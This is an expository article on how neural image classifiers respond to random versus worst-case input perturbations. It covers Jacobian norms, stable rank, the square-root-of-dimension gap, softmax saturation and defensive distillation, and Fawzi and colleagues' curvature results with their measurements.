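# Average-case and worst-case input sensitivity of neural networks

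## What do average-case and worst-case sensitivity measure?

Input sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when its input changes a little. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier usually gives the same answer when random static is added to a picture, even if the static is visible. For almost any picture, though, some change too faint to see makes the same network answer differently. Average-case sensitivity measures the response to random changes such as static, while worst-case sensitivity measures the response to the most damaging change of a given size.

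Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured this contrast in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose intensities run from 0 to 1. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified 5% of the images when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 was added to every pixel. It misclassified all of them after changes that an optimisation procedure had tailored to that network, which averaged only 0.058 per pixel. In Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares over all pixels, the noise moved each image by about 8.4 and the tailored change by about 1.6. In their most extreme example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still classified 51% of them correctly.

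This comes from the direction of the changes, not their size, since the harmless changes were larger. The Jacobian lets us compare directions.

### The Jacobian and its two norms

A network's input x is a list of d numbers, and its output f(x) is a list of k numbers. For MNIST, d is 784 and k is 10. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and d is 150,528 for the ImageNet networks studied in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023).

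The last layer outputs k raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability and is the network's prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the boundary between two classes i and j as the set where their logits are equal. The margin at an input x is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit, and it is zero on the boundary.

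The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It has k rows and d columns, and the entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j changes. For a small change Δ,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)Δ.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that the approximation is exact as long as x + Δ stays in the same region as x.

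Suppose a toy network with three inputs and two logits has a Jacobian J at some x with rows (3, 2, 2) and (2, 3, −2). To first order, a step of length 1 along the first input changes the logits by (3, 2), which has length 3.6. The same step along the third input changes them by (2, −2), which has length 2.8. The gain, or the length of the logit change per unit of input step, therefore depends on the direction. The singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ... are the gains along the principal directions, and they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. Here JJᵀ has rows (17, 8) and (8, 17) and eigenvalues 25 and 9, so σ1 = 5 and σ2 = 3. The gain is 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and 3 along (1, −1, 4)/√18. A small step along (2, −2, −1)/3, which is perpendicular to both, does not change the logits to first order.

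The Frobenius norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Both formulas give √34, about 5.83, in the toy example. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ1, which is 5 here. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm, because its square is σ1² plus the squares of the other singular values.

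The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm. This can seem wrong because the literature ties the Frobenius norm to the average case and the spectral norm to the worst case, and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

### Why the Frobenius norm stands for an average

The puzzle goes away once the length of a random change enters the calculation. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the standard derivation for the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, and the algebra is the same for logits. Add to x a noise vector Δ whose d coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance s². To first order, output i changes by the sum over j of JᵢⱼΔⱼ. Squaring this sum produces products of pairs of noise coordinates. Products of two different coordinates average to zero, because the coordinates are independent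 and each has mean zero. The squares average to s². What survives, added up over all outputs, is

expected squared output change ≈ s² × (sum of all Jᵢⱼ²) = s² × (Frobenius norm)².

With s = 0.1 the toy network's expected squared change is 0.01 × 34 = 0.34, a root-mean-square change of 0.58.

A noise vector with standard deviation s in each of its d coordinates has an expected squared length of ds², because each coordinate adds s². The root-mean-square output change per unit of input change is therefore the Frobenius norm divided by √d, which is the average-case sensitivity. For the toy network it is √(34/3), or 3.37, below the spectral norm of 5. The noise need not be Gaussian. The result holds whenever the coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance, as with random plus and minus signs or a direction drawn uniformly at random.

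The worst case comes out of the same bookkeeping. Any direction of length 1 is a combination of the d principal directions, with weights c1, c2, ... whose squares add up to 1, and the squared output change along it is

σ1²c1² + σ2²c2² + ...

This sum is largest when all the weight is on the first direction, where the output change is σ1. The spectral norm is therefore the maximum gain over all unit directions, which is the worst-case sensitivity to first order. For a random direction, each squared weight averages 1/d, so the sum averages the squared Frobenius norm divided by d. This average includes the directions in which the network does not respond. An ImageNet network with 1,000 logits has at most 1,000 nonzero singular values across 150,528 input directions.

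The worst-to-average ratio is worst-case sensitivity divided by average-case sensitivity at one input. It is 5/3.37, or about 1.5, for the toy network, and can be as large as √d. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which is 34/25, or 1.36, in the example. It roughly measures how many directions share the sensitivity.

Roth and colleagues find the worst direction with the power method, which avoids searching through every direction. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, and rescales to length 1, which turns the vector towards the direction of σ1. Roth and colleagues also define the maximum gain for other measures of length, such as the largest change in any single pixel. Worst-case sensitivity without further qualification uses Euclidean length for both the input and the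 output.

### A large output change need not change the class

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen either to alter the output as much as possible or to change the predicted class. These aims can require different perturbations, as they do in the toy network. Its most sensitive direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, raises both logits by 3.5 per unit step, so the margin stays the same, and no step along this direction reaches the decision boundary while the linear approximation holds. The margin changes fastest, by 4.2 per unit step, along the direction of σ2, which is (1, −1, 4), the difference of the Jacobian's two rows.

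The softmax Jacobian ignores changes that add the same number to every logit, since these leave the probabilities unchanged. However, it also depends on the network's confidence. With two classes at probabilities p and 1 − p, the probability p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the logit difference. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so two inputs with identical logit Jacobians can differ about 25-fold in softmax sensitivity because the network is more confident at one of them. Novak and colleagues chose the softmax Jacobian because the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well, a reason specific to their purpose. Any sensitivity figure needs a note of which Jacobian was used.

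### Directions, inputs and the size of the change

The words "average" and "worst" conflate three separate choices. So far we have discussed only the choice over directions at one input, and even that has options between the average and the worst case. For example, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train for robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them.

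A network also has a different Jacobian at every input, so a sensitivity measure must combine them. Novak and colleagues average the Frobenius norm over test points, so they average over both directions and inputs. Khromov and Singh average the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian over training points, which measures the worst direction at an average input. They caution that this mean can be far below the maximum over the same points and cannot by itself support claims about the network's largest gain. A measure based on distance to the decision boundary must also combine values across inputs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define a classifier's adversarial robustness as the average distance from a data point to the boundary. The margin of a support vector machine is the smallest such distance over the training points.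 Both measure distance in the worst-case direction, but the average can be much larger than the minimum if a few points lie close to the boundary.

Sensitivity measures also differ in the size of the input change they cover. A Jacobian covers only vanishingly small changes. For example, the function max(0, 100(x − 0.1)) has derivative zero at x = 0, yet increasing x to 0.2 raises its value to 10. The Lipschitz constant covers changes of any size. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in a region (the local constant) or in the whole input space (the global constant). For this function, it is 100 on any interval around zero that extends past 0.1.

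Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that the Lipschitz constant over a region equals the largest operator norm of the Jacobian in that region. The operator norm is the spectral norm when input and output lengths are both Euclidean. ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, so there the theorem uses limits of nearby Jacobians and weighted averages of those limits. Therefore, moving the input from x to another point in a ball around x changes the output by at most the distance moved times the largest Jacobian norm in the ball.

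The global constant has to hold even for very distant inputs, so it can be loose and miss the network's local behaviour, as *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) notes. Roth and colleagues give the example of an ideal robust classifier, which would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. Its global constant would be huge, but its sensitivity at every real image would be close to zero. The exact constant is also NP-hard to compute, so Khromov and Singh bound it from below by the Jacobian's largest spectral norm at any training point, and from above by the product of the layers' own constants. In a two-dimensional test problem, they could also estimate it by sampling a million points across the whole domain. The lower bound was 135.8, the sampled value 144.2 and the upper bound 389.1.

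Accuracy under noise and accuracy under attack also concern finite changes, but they measure how often the network is right, not how much its output changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy at radius ε as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and still classifies correctly after any change of size up to ε. Accuracy under a particular attack can be higher than robust accuracy but never lower, because the attack may miss a change that would cause an error.

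Accuracy depends on the margin as well as on sensitivity. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits in Euclidean length, Brau and colleagues' certificate guarantees that no input change shorter than the margin divided by √2·L alters the class. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten raises both of its logit sensitivities tenfold, but it also raises the margin tenfold and leaves every prediction the same under any noise or attack. Raw Jacobian norms are therefore a poor basis for comparing the robustness of two networks unless their margins are comparable.

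| Measure | Over directions | Over inputs | Size of change | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over data | average, once divided by √d | average | infinitesimal | Novak and colleagues |
| Mean spectral norm of the Jacobian over data | worst | average | infinitesimal | Khromov and Singh |
| Local Lipschitz constant | worst | worst in a region | any, within the region | Jordan and Dimakis |
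| Global Lipschitz constant | worst | worst anywhere | any | Brau and colleagues |
| Accuracy under random noise | average | average | finite | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Accuracy under attack | worst that the attack finds | average | finite | Szegedy and colleagues |

A fair comparison of average-case and worst-case sensitivity changes only the directions column. Comparing the two mean Jacobian norms does this, after the division by √d, and so does comparing the two accuracies if the noise and the attack have the same length. Comparing a mean Frobenius norm with a global Lipschitz constant changes all three choices.

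### Where the contrast came from

Brau and colleagues trace the study of worst-case perturbations to two independent starting points. Biggio and colleagues treated them as a security problem, in which an attacker alters an input to evade a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues found them in deep image classifiers and coined the name "adversarial examples", which they described as low-probability "pockets" in the input space that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. Their work therefore already compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues formalized this comparison by defining robustness to random and to adversarial changes separately, and proved that for linear classifiers the two differ by a factor proportional to √d.

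Research at the time focused more on the worst case. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) notes that comparatively few studies had examined what underlies average-case robustness. Novak and colleagues were an exception. They wrote that work on adversarial examples relates "highly specific perturbations" to an equally specific kind of generalisation, namely performance on a tiny adversarial subset of the data. Their own paper studies typical generalisation and average-case sensitivity, meaning sensitivity in random directions around ordinary test images.

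## How far apart can the two be at a single input?

By the definition of the stable rank, the Frobenius norm equals σ1 times the square root of the stable rank. To first order, dividing the worst-case sensitivity, σ1, by the average-case sensitivity, the Frobenius norm over √d, therefore cancels σ1:

worst-to-average ratio = σ1 / (σ1 × √(stable rank) / √d) = √(d / stable rank).

The ratio of worst-case to average-case sensitivity depends on the input dimension and on how many directions the sensitivity is spread across. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the Jacobian, so a very sensitive network and a very insensitive one can have the same ratio.

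### The stable rank cannot exceed the number of outputs

Dividing the sum σ1² + σ2² + ... by σ1² gives

stable rank = 1 + (σ2/σ1)² + (σ3/σ1)² + ...

No singular value is larger than σ1, so each term lies between 0 and 1. The stable rank is therefore at least 1 and at most the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of the matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) give these bounds for any nonzero matrix in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*. A Jacobian with k rows has rank at most k, so its stable rank is also at most k. The stable rank equals the rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and can be much lower when they differ. For example, if each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank stays below 4/3 however many there are.

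Softmax outputs can vary in at most k − 1 dimensions, because the k probabilities always add up to 1 and so their changes add up to 0. By the chain rule, the softmax Jacobian is the logit Jacobian multiplied on the left by the k × k matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this matrix sends the all-ones vector to zero. Its rank is therefore at most k − 1, which also bounds the rank, and hence the stable rank, of the softmax Jacobian.

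With two classes, the softmax Jacobian therefore has a stable rank of exactly 1 wherever it is not zero, and the ratio is exactly √d. The toy network with three inputs and two logits had a ratio of about 1.5 for its logits, but its ratio for the probabilities is √3, or about 1.73. The ratio thus depends on which output is measured. It also depends on the input units, so it can change when a programmer divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation before training. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can move its stable rank from the minimum to the maximum.

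The table gives the possible range for three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 10 classes, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

| Collection | Inputs d | Classes k | Lowest ratio, logits | Lowest ratio, softmax | Highest ratio, √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 55 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 388 |

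On CIFAR-10, the worst direction is thus about 18 to 55 times as effective as a typical random one. The ImageNet range starts lower, despite the much larger images, because 1,000 classes allow a much higher stable rank. Where a trained network falls within its range has to be measured.

### The gap comes from the division by √d

The Frobenius norm is larger than the spectral norm by a factor of the square root of the stable rank. For a 10-class network, this factor is at most √10, or about 3.2. The factor of 55 on CIFAR-10 comes from dividing by √d, and the difference between the two norms only reduces it.

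A small Frobenius norm therefore rules out a large spectral norm at the same input. Suppose the logit Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 network has a Frobenius norm of 5.5 at some image. The network's average-case sensitivity there is 0.1, and its worst-case sensitivity is between 5.5/√10, about 1.7, and 5.5. Multiplying 0.1 by √3,072 recovers the upper end of this range, and dividing the result by √10 gives the lower end. So, to first order, the response to random noise at a single input determines the worst case there to within a factor of √k. In practice, the mistake is usually to read the 0.1 as a limit on worst-case sensitivity.

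Within that range, a higher stable rank means lower worst-case sensitivity. *MSign* (2026), a paper about the weight matrices of large language models, states that for a fixed Frobenius norm, the spectral norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the stable rank. Two networks that respond equally to noise can therefore differ in their worst case, and the one that spreads its sensitivity over more directions has the lower worst-case sensitivity.

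A large ratio can be useful. For a linear map, it is the most by which the map can amplify a signal relative to random noise of the same length. A signal of length 1 along the most sensitive direction produces an output of length σ1, whereas noise of length 1 typically produces an output of length σ1 divided by the ratio. Ipsen and Saibaba recount an equivalent bound from work on the noise stability of deep networks, in which a layer can pass on its input largely undisturbed by noise only if its stable rank is low. A classifier needs some of this selectivity to respond to the shapes in a picture while ignoring static. The selectivity becomes a weakness when a person would not notice a change along the most sensitive direction.

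### Why random steps miss the sensitive directions

When a network has one dominant direction, the effect of a step depends on the cosine of the angle between the step and that direction. A step along the direction gets the full gain σ1, and a step at right angles to it gets none of that gain.

As in the derivation of average-case sensitivity, the squared cosine between a random step and any given direction averages 1/d. With d = 3,072, the typical cosine is 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The cosine is nearly Gaussian with mean zero, and 0.1 is about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, so a random step has about a 1 in 70 million chance of a cosine above 0.1 with a given direction. A step with a cosine of 0.1 to the worst direction would still have only a tenth of the worst-case effect. The chance of a cosine above 0.5 is below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰, so random sampling would not find anything close to the worst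 direction in practice.

Having several sensitive directions narrows the gap between average-case and worst-case sensitivity only a little. To first order, the logits of a CIFAR-10 network respond to at most 10 of the 3,072 perpendicular input directions. On average, a random step puts at most 10/3,072 of its squared length (about 0.3%) into those directions. The rest changes the image, perhaps visibly, but to first order doesn't change the logits.

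An attacker can compute a sensitive direction rather than search for one at random, since backpropagation gives the gradient of any output with respect to all the inputs in one backward pass. Unlike random noise of the same length, a gradient step lies entirely along the direction in which that output locally changes fastest.

### From the Jacobian to the decision boundary

Whether the predicted class changes depends on the margin, the difference between two logits. Its gradient g is the difference between the corresponding rows of the logit Jacobian. The margin changes fastest along g, by the length of g per unit step, while a random unit step typically changes it by the length of g divided by √d. The ratio for a particular pair of classes is therefore always √d, whatever the stable rank of the whole Jacobian. The stable rank matters for how far the whole output vector can move.

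Suppose a two-class network takes images with d = 3,072, and at one image the margin is 10, the margin's gradient has length 20, and the logits are linear nearby. The decision boundary is then 10/20 = 0.5 away. A random step of length 0.5 typically changes the margin by only 0.5 × 20/√3,072, or about 0.18, so the prediction stays the same. A random step would typically need a length of about 28 to change the margin by 10.

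The logit Jacobian shows the danger here. The margin's gradient cannot be longer than √2·σ1, so σ1 is at least 14. The softmax probabilities make the input look much safer. The predicted class has a probability of 0.99995, and the gradient of that probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, which gives it a length of only about 0.0009. The next table gives values along a straight line from the image towards the boundary.

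| Distance moved | Margin | Probability of the original class | Length of its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

The gradient grows more than 5,000-fold over a distance of half a unit. Extrapolating from the starting point would suggest that a step of length 550 is needed to bring the probability down to 0.5, but two images of this size with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 55 apart.

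This does not contradict the inequality between the norms. The softmax Jacobian here has only one nonzero singular value, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, and both are tiny. But a Jacobian describes only the effect of vanishingly small changes to the image, and the probabilities hardly move until the image is close to the boundary.

### How softmax saturation works

The flattening comes from the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because the other probabilities sum to 1 − pᵢ. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest of these row sums, so the norm of the matrix is at most 2pₘₐₓ(1 − pₘₐₓ), where pₘₐₓ is the largest probability. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives this bound in a study of transformers, which apply softmax inside the network as well as at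 the end. The bound never exceeds 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that 1/2 is the best possible constant. The norm approaches 1/2 when two classes share nearly all the probability equally.

Both norms of the softmax Jacobian are therefore at most 2p(1 − p) times the corresponding norms of the logit Jacobian. At the starting point of the example, this factor is about 0.00009. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* also explains why the factor is so small. For a change v in the logits, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v is the variance of the entries of v when a class is drawn at random with probabilities p. If one class has almost all the probability, the draw nearly always returns the same entry, so the variance is close to zero even when v is large.

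Scaling up the logits can therefore make the gradient tiny at almost any vulnerable input. If every logit in the example were ten times larger, the boundary would still be 0.5 away, but the gradient of the probability would drop to about 10⁻⁴¹. With logits ten times smaller, the gradient would be about 0.4.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a proposed defence that worked in this way. Defensive distillation trains a network to match the probabilities of an earlier one, dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature during training. Removing the division for normal use leaves the logits far too large. At a temperature of 100, the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. A standard attack, which tries to push an image into a chosen class by changing few pixels, succeeded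 only 0.45% of the time on the distilled network.

That attack followed the gradients of the logits and weighted changes in all of them equally, including changes in very negative logits that have no effect on the prediction. Switching to the gradients of the probabilities did not help at first, because those had vanished. Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by the temperature again before computing gradients and slightly changed how the attack scores pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time, though Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The defence had made the sensitivity harder to measure but had not moved the boundary.

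The softmax can also saturate on the wrong class. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and found that the softmax output for the wrong class reached nearly 100% after a couple of iterations, while its logit kept growing. An image deep inside the wrong class therefore has a small softmax Jacobian too. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found that some misclassified test images had a Jacobian norm many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, so a large softmax Jacobian suggests an error, but a small one is weak evidence that the classification is correct.

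### When the limit applies to each pixel

So far, the attacker's budget has been a Euclidean length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines robustness in terms of a norm and a radius, and much research uses a norm that instead limits how much any single pixel may change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the most common limit for CIFAR images, 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072, about 1.7.

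The classic argument for this case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a linear model whose output is the sum of the pixels multiplied by weights w1, ..., wd. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by exactly ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative (or the reverse). Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, and all the contributions have the same sign. The output changes by

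ε × (|w1| + |w2| + ... + |wd|).

If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions have the same sizes as before, but their random signs make them mostly cancel. Their variances add, so the typical change is ε times the Euclidean norm of the weights. For per-pixel perturbations, the worst-to-average ratio is therefore the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean norm.

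This ratio ranges from 1, when a single pixel has all the weight, to √d, when all the weights have the same absolute value. If 100 pixels share the weight equally and the others have none, it is 10. With Gaussian weights it is about 0.8 × √d, or 44 for a CIFAR image. In the Euclidean case the ratio for a single output is √d however the weights are distributed, because the attacker can put the whole budget into a few pixels. A per-pixel limit prevents this, so the ratio then depends on how widely the network's sensitivity is spread across the image.

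In the earlier example, with a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 20, random changes of ±8/255 typically move the margin by about 0.6. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, choosing each sign to reduce the margin lowers it by about 35, and a change of 2.3/255 per pixel is enough to reach the boundary. If one pixel carries the whole gradient, the worst-case change also moves the margin by only about 0.6, and that pixel would have to change by 0.5 to reach the boundary.

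Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a model can have adversarial examples without being highly nonlinear, as long as its input has enough dimensions. They tested this on a logistic regression, a linear model for which the argument is exact, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when each pixel moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. Pixels in these images are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits after such a change. For neural networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, which gives a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The same reasoning suggests why defensive distillation was unlikely to work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that distillation aims to prevent overfitting, which might remove "blind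 spots" in a highly nonlinear network but does nothing about vulnerability caused by local linearity.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) covers the Euclidean and per-pixel cases with one formula. To first order, the largest increase in the loss is the perturbation budget times the dual norm of the gradient. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If it limits the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean norm. If it limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, because the attacker does best by changing only the most sensitive pixel.

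With several outputs, the sum of absolute values is a cruder guide to worst-case sensitivity. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) note in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that the sum of the absolute entries of the logit Jacobian lies between its Frobenius norm and √(dk) times that norm. For CIFAR-10, √(dk) is about 175. A small Frobenius norm therefore still limits how far a perturbation with a per-pixel budget can move the logits, but much more loosely than with a Euclidean budget. The sum also overstates the worst case because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, a single perturbation usually cannot match the signs of every class's weights at once.

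Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct the growth rate in the original argument. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the worst change as ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight, and inferred that it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. That holds if the average weight stays the same as images get larger. In practice, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer, engineers initialise networks with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, d. A typical weight then shrinks like 1/√d, so the worst change, which comes from choosing the sign of each input's change to match its weight, grows like √d. Random changes of ±ε have about the same effect at any image size, because the Euclidean norm of the weights stays close to 1.

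## Do trained networks follow the square-root-of-dimension rule?

The factor of √d between random and worst-case steps applies to the distance to a label change only if the linear approximation stays accurate up to the decision boundary. In a random direction, the boundary can be hundreds of times further away than its nearest point, and it could curve a lot over that distance. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues calculated how much the boundary can curve before the rule fails, then measured the distances on trained image classifiers.

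### Noise that is partly random and partly chosen

They study the Euclidean length of the shortest step that changes the predicted class, under three restrictions on the step. In the random regime, the step must lie along one randomly drawn direction, forwards or backwards. In the adversarial regime, it may point anywhere, so its length is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, written r below. In the semi-random regime, the attacker picks the shortest label-changing step within a random m-dimensional subspace, which is the set of all combinations of m random directions. The random and adversarial regimes are the special cases m = 1 and m = d.

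Theorem 1 covers linear classifiers. With high probability, the distance to a label change inside the subspace is close to

√(d/m) × r.

For an ImageNet network, the factor is 10 when m is 1% of d, 123 when m is 10, and 388 for a single random direction.

The proof is short. In a linear classifier, the gradient g of the margin is the same everywhere, so r is the margin divided by the length of g. Inside the subspace, only the projection of g onto the subspace can reduce the margin, so the distance there is the margin divided by the length of that projection. The ratio of this distance to r is therefore the length of g divided by the length of its projection. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent, up to a rotation, to projecting a random vector onto the first m coordinates. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/d, so the first m add up to about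 m/d. The projection of g is therefore about √(m/d) times as long as g, which makes the ratio about √(d/m), the factor in the theorem. With several classes, the same argument applies to each rival class, and the probabilities of failure add up.

The percentage by which the true distance can differ from √(d/m) × r depends on m and not on d, because a sum of many squared coordinates varies less, relative to its size, than a sum of few. For a 1,000-class linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and m equal to 1% of d, the theorem's formulas give a range of 9.2r to 11r with 95% probability.

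For a single direction, the rule gives only an order of magnitude. The cosine between a random direction and g is nearly Gaussian, so for a two-class linear classifier the median distance to the boundary is about 1.5 × √d × r. A quarter of directions reach the boundary before 0.87 × √d × r, and another quarter reach it only beyond 3.1 × √d × r. The 2015 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also gives the factor for random noise only up to constants, which depend on how often the noise may change the label.

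When noise favours some directions over others, the gap between average-case and worst-case sensitivity also depends on the classifier's weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the √d growth for a wider family of noise distributions, provided the weight vector is chosen at random. This condition excludes cases such as a classifier that relies on a single pixel, for which the gap disappears when the change to each pixel is limited.

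### How curvature breaks the rule

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the 2016 paper needs a measure of curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, it takes the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at that point and stays entirely inside that side's class region, and keeps the smaller of the two radii. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary, R, describes its sharpest bend, and the curvature κ is 1/R. A flat boundary has κ = 0 because balls of any size fit against it, while a spherical boundary of radius R has κ = 1/R.

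If the nearest boundary point is a distance r away, a step in a random m-dimensional subspace travels about r√(d/m) sideways before it crosses the boundary. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R curves away from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R), which here is r²d/(2mR). The boundary can be treated as flat only if this deviation is small compared with r, which means r/R must be small compared with m/d.

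If the boundary wraps around the image, random directions reach it sooner than the square-root rule predicts. Suppose the image's class occupies a ball of radius 10r and the image lies at distance r from its surface. In a random subspace whose dimension m is 1% of the input dimension d, the distance to a label change is typically 3.6r, while the rule predicts 10r. In a single random direction with ImageNet's d, the distance is about 4.3r, while the rule predicts 388r, so the large gap between random and adversarial perturbations would mostly disappear. If the rival class occupies the ball instead, random directions may miss it. For m at 1% of d, a typical subspace does not touch the ball unless its radius is about 200r or more.

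Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee. For two classes it requires

κ × r ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is a constant that is close to 1 when m is large. Under that condition the rule holds up to a correction that grows with κ × r × d/m. A corollary extends the result to many classes and limits the correction: the distance can be at most 12.5% shorter or 45% longer than in the linear case. The condition applies only to boundaries between pairs of classes, and only to rival classes close enough to matter. Points where the boundaries of two rival classes meet can form sharp corners even in a linear classifier, and the corollary allows for them.

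The condition gets stricter as the subspace shrinks. Leaving ζ aside, the radius of the sharpest bend must be at least 500r when m is 1% of d, 5,000r when m is 0.1% of d, and about 750,000r for a single direction on ImageNet. Including ζ, which is about 1,100 for a single direction at 80% confidence, raises the last figure to about 800 million r. The theorem therefore gives almost no information about purely random noise unless the boundary is practically flat.

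### The measurements of 2016

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and on VGG-F and VGG-19, two larger ones trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images they drew a random subspace, searched for the shortest label-changing step inside it and in the whole space, and divided the first length by the second. Multiplying the result by √(m/d) gives a normalised ratio that equals 1 if the rule is exact. The table gives the average ratios. The last two columns compare the result at m/d = 1/100 with what I calculate for a flat boundary between two classes.

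| Network (images) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 | Spread at 1/100 | Flat boundary at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.33 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 | ± 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.14 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 | ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

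The measurements agree closely with the rule. On MNIST, 1% of the input dimensions is only about 8, and the wide spread is about what chance alone would produce with a flat boundary. The ImageNet subspaces have about 1,500 dimensions, so chance contributes little there, and the 4% excess is probably a small but real departure from the flat-boundary prediction. The excess could also come from the search, which approximates both distances and may overestimate one more than the other.

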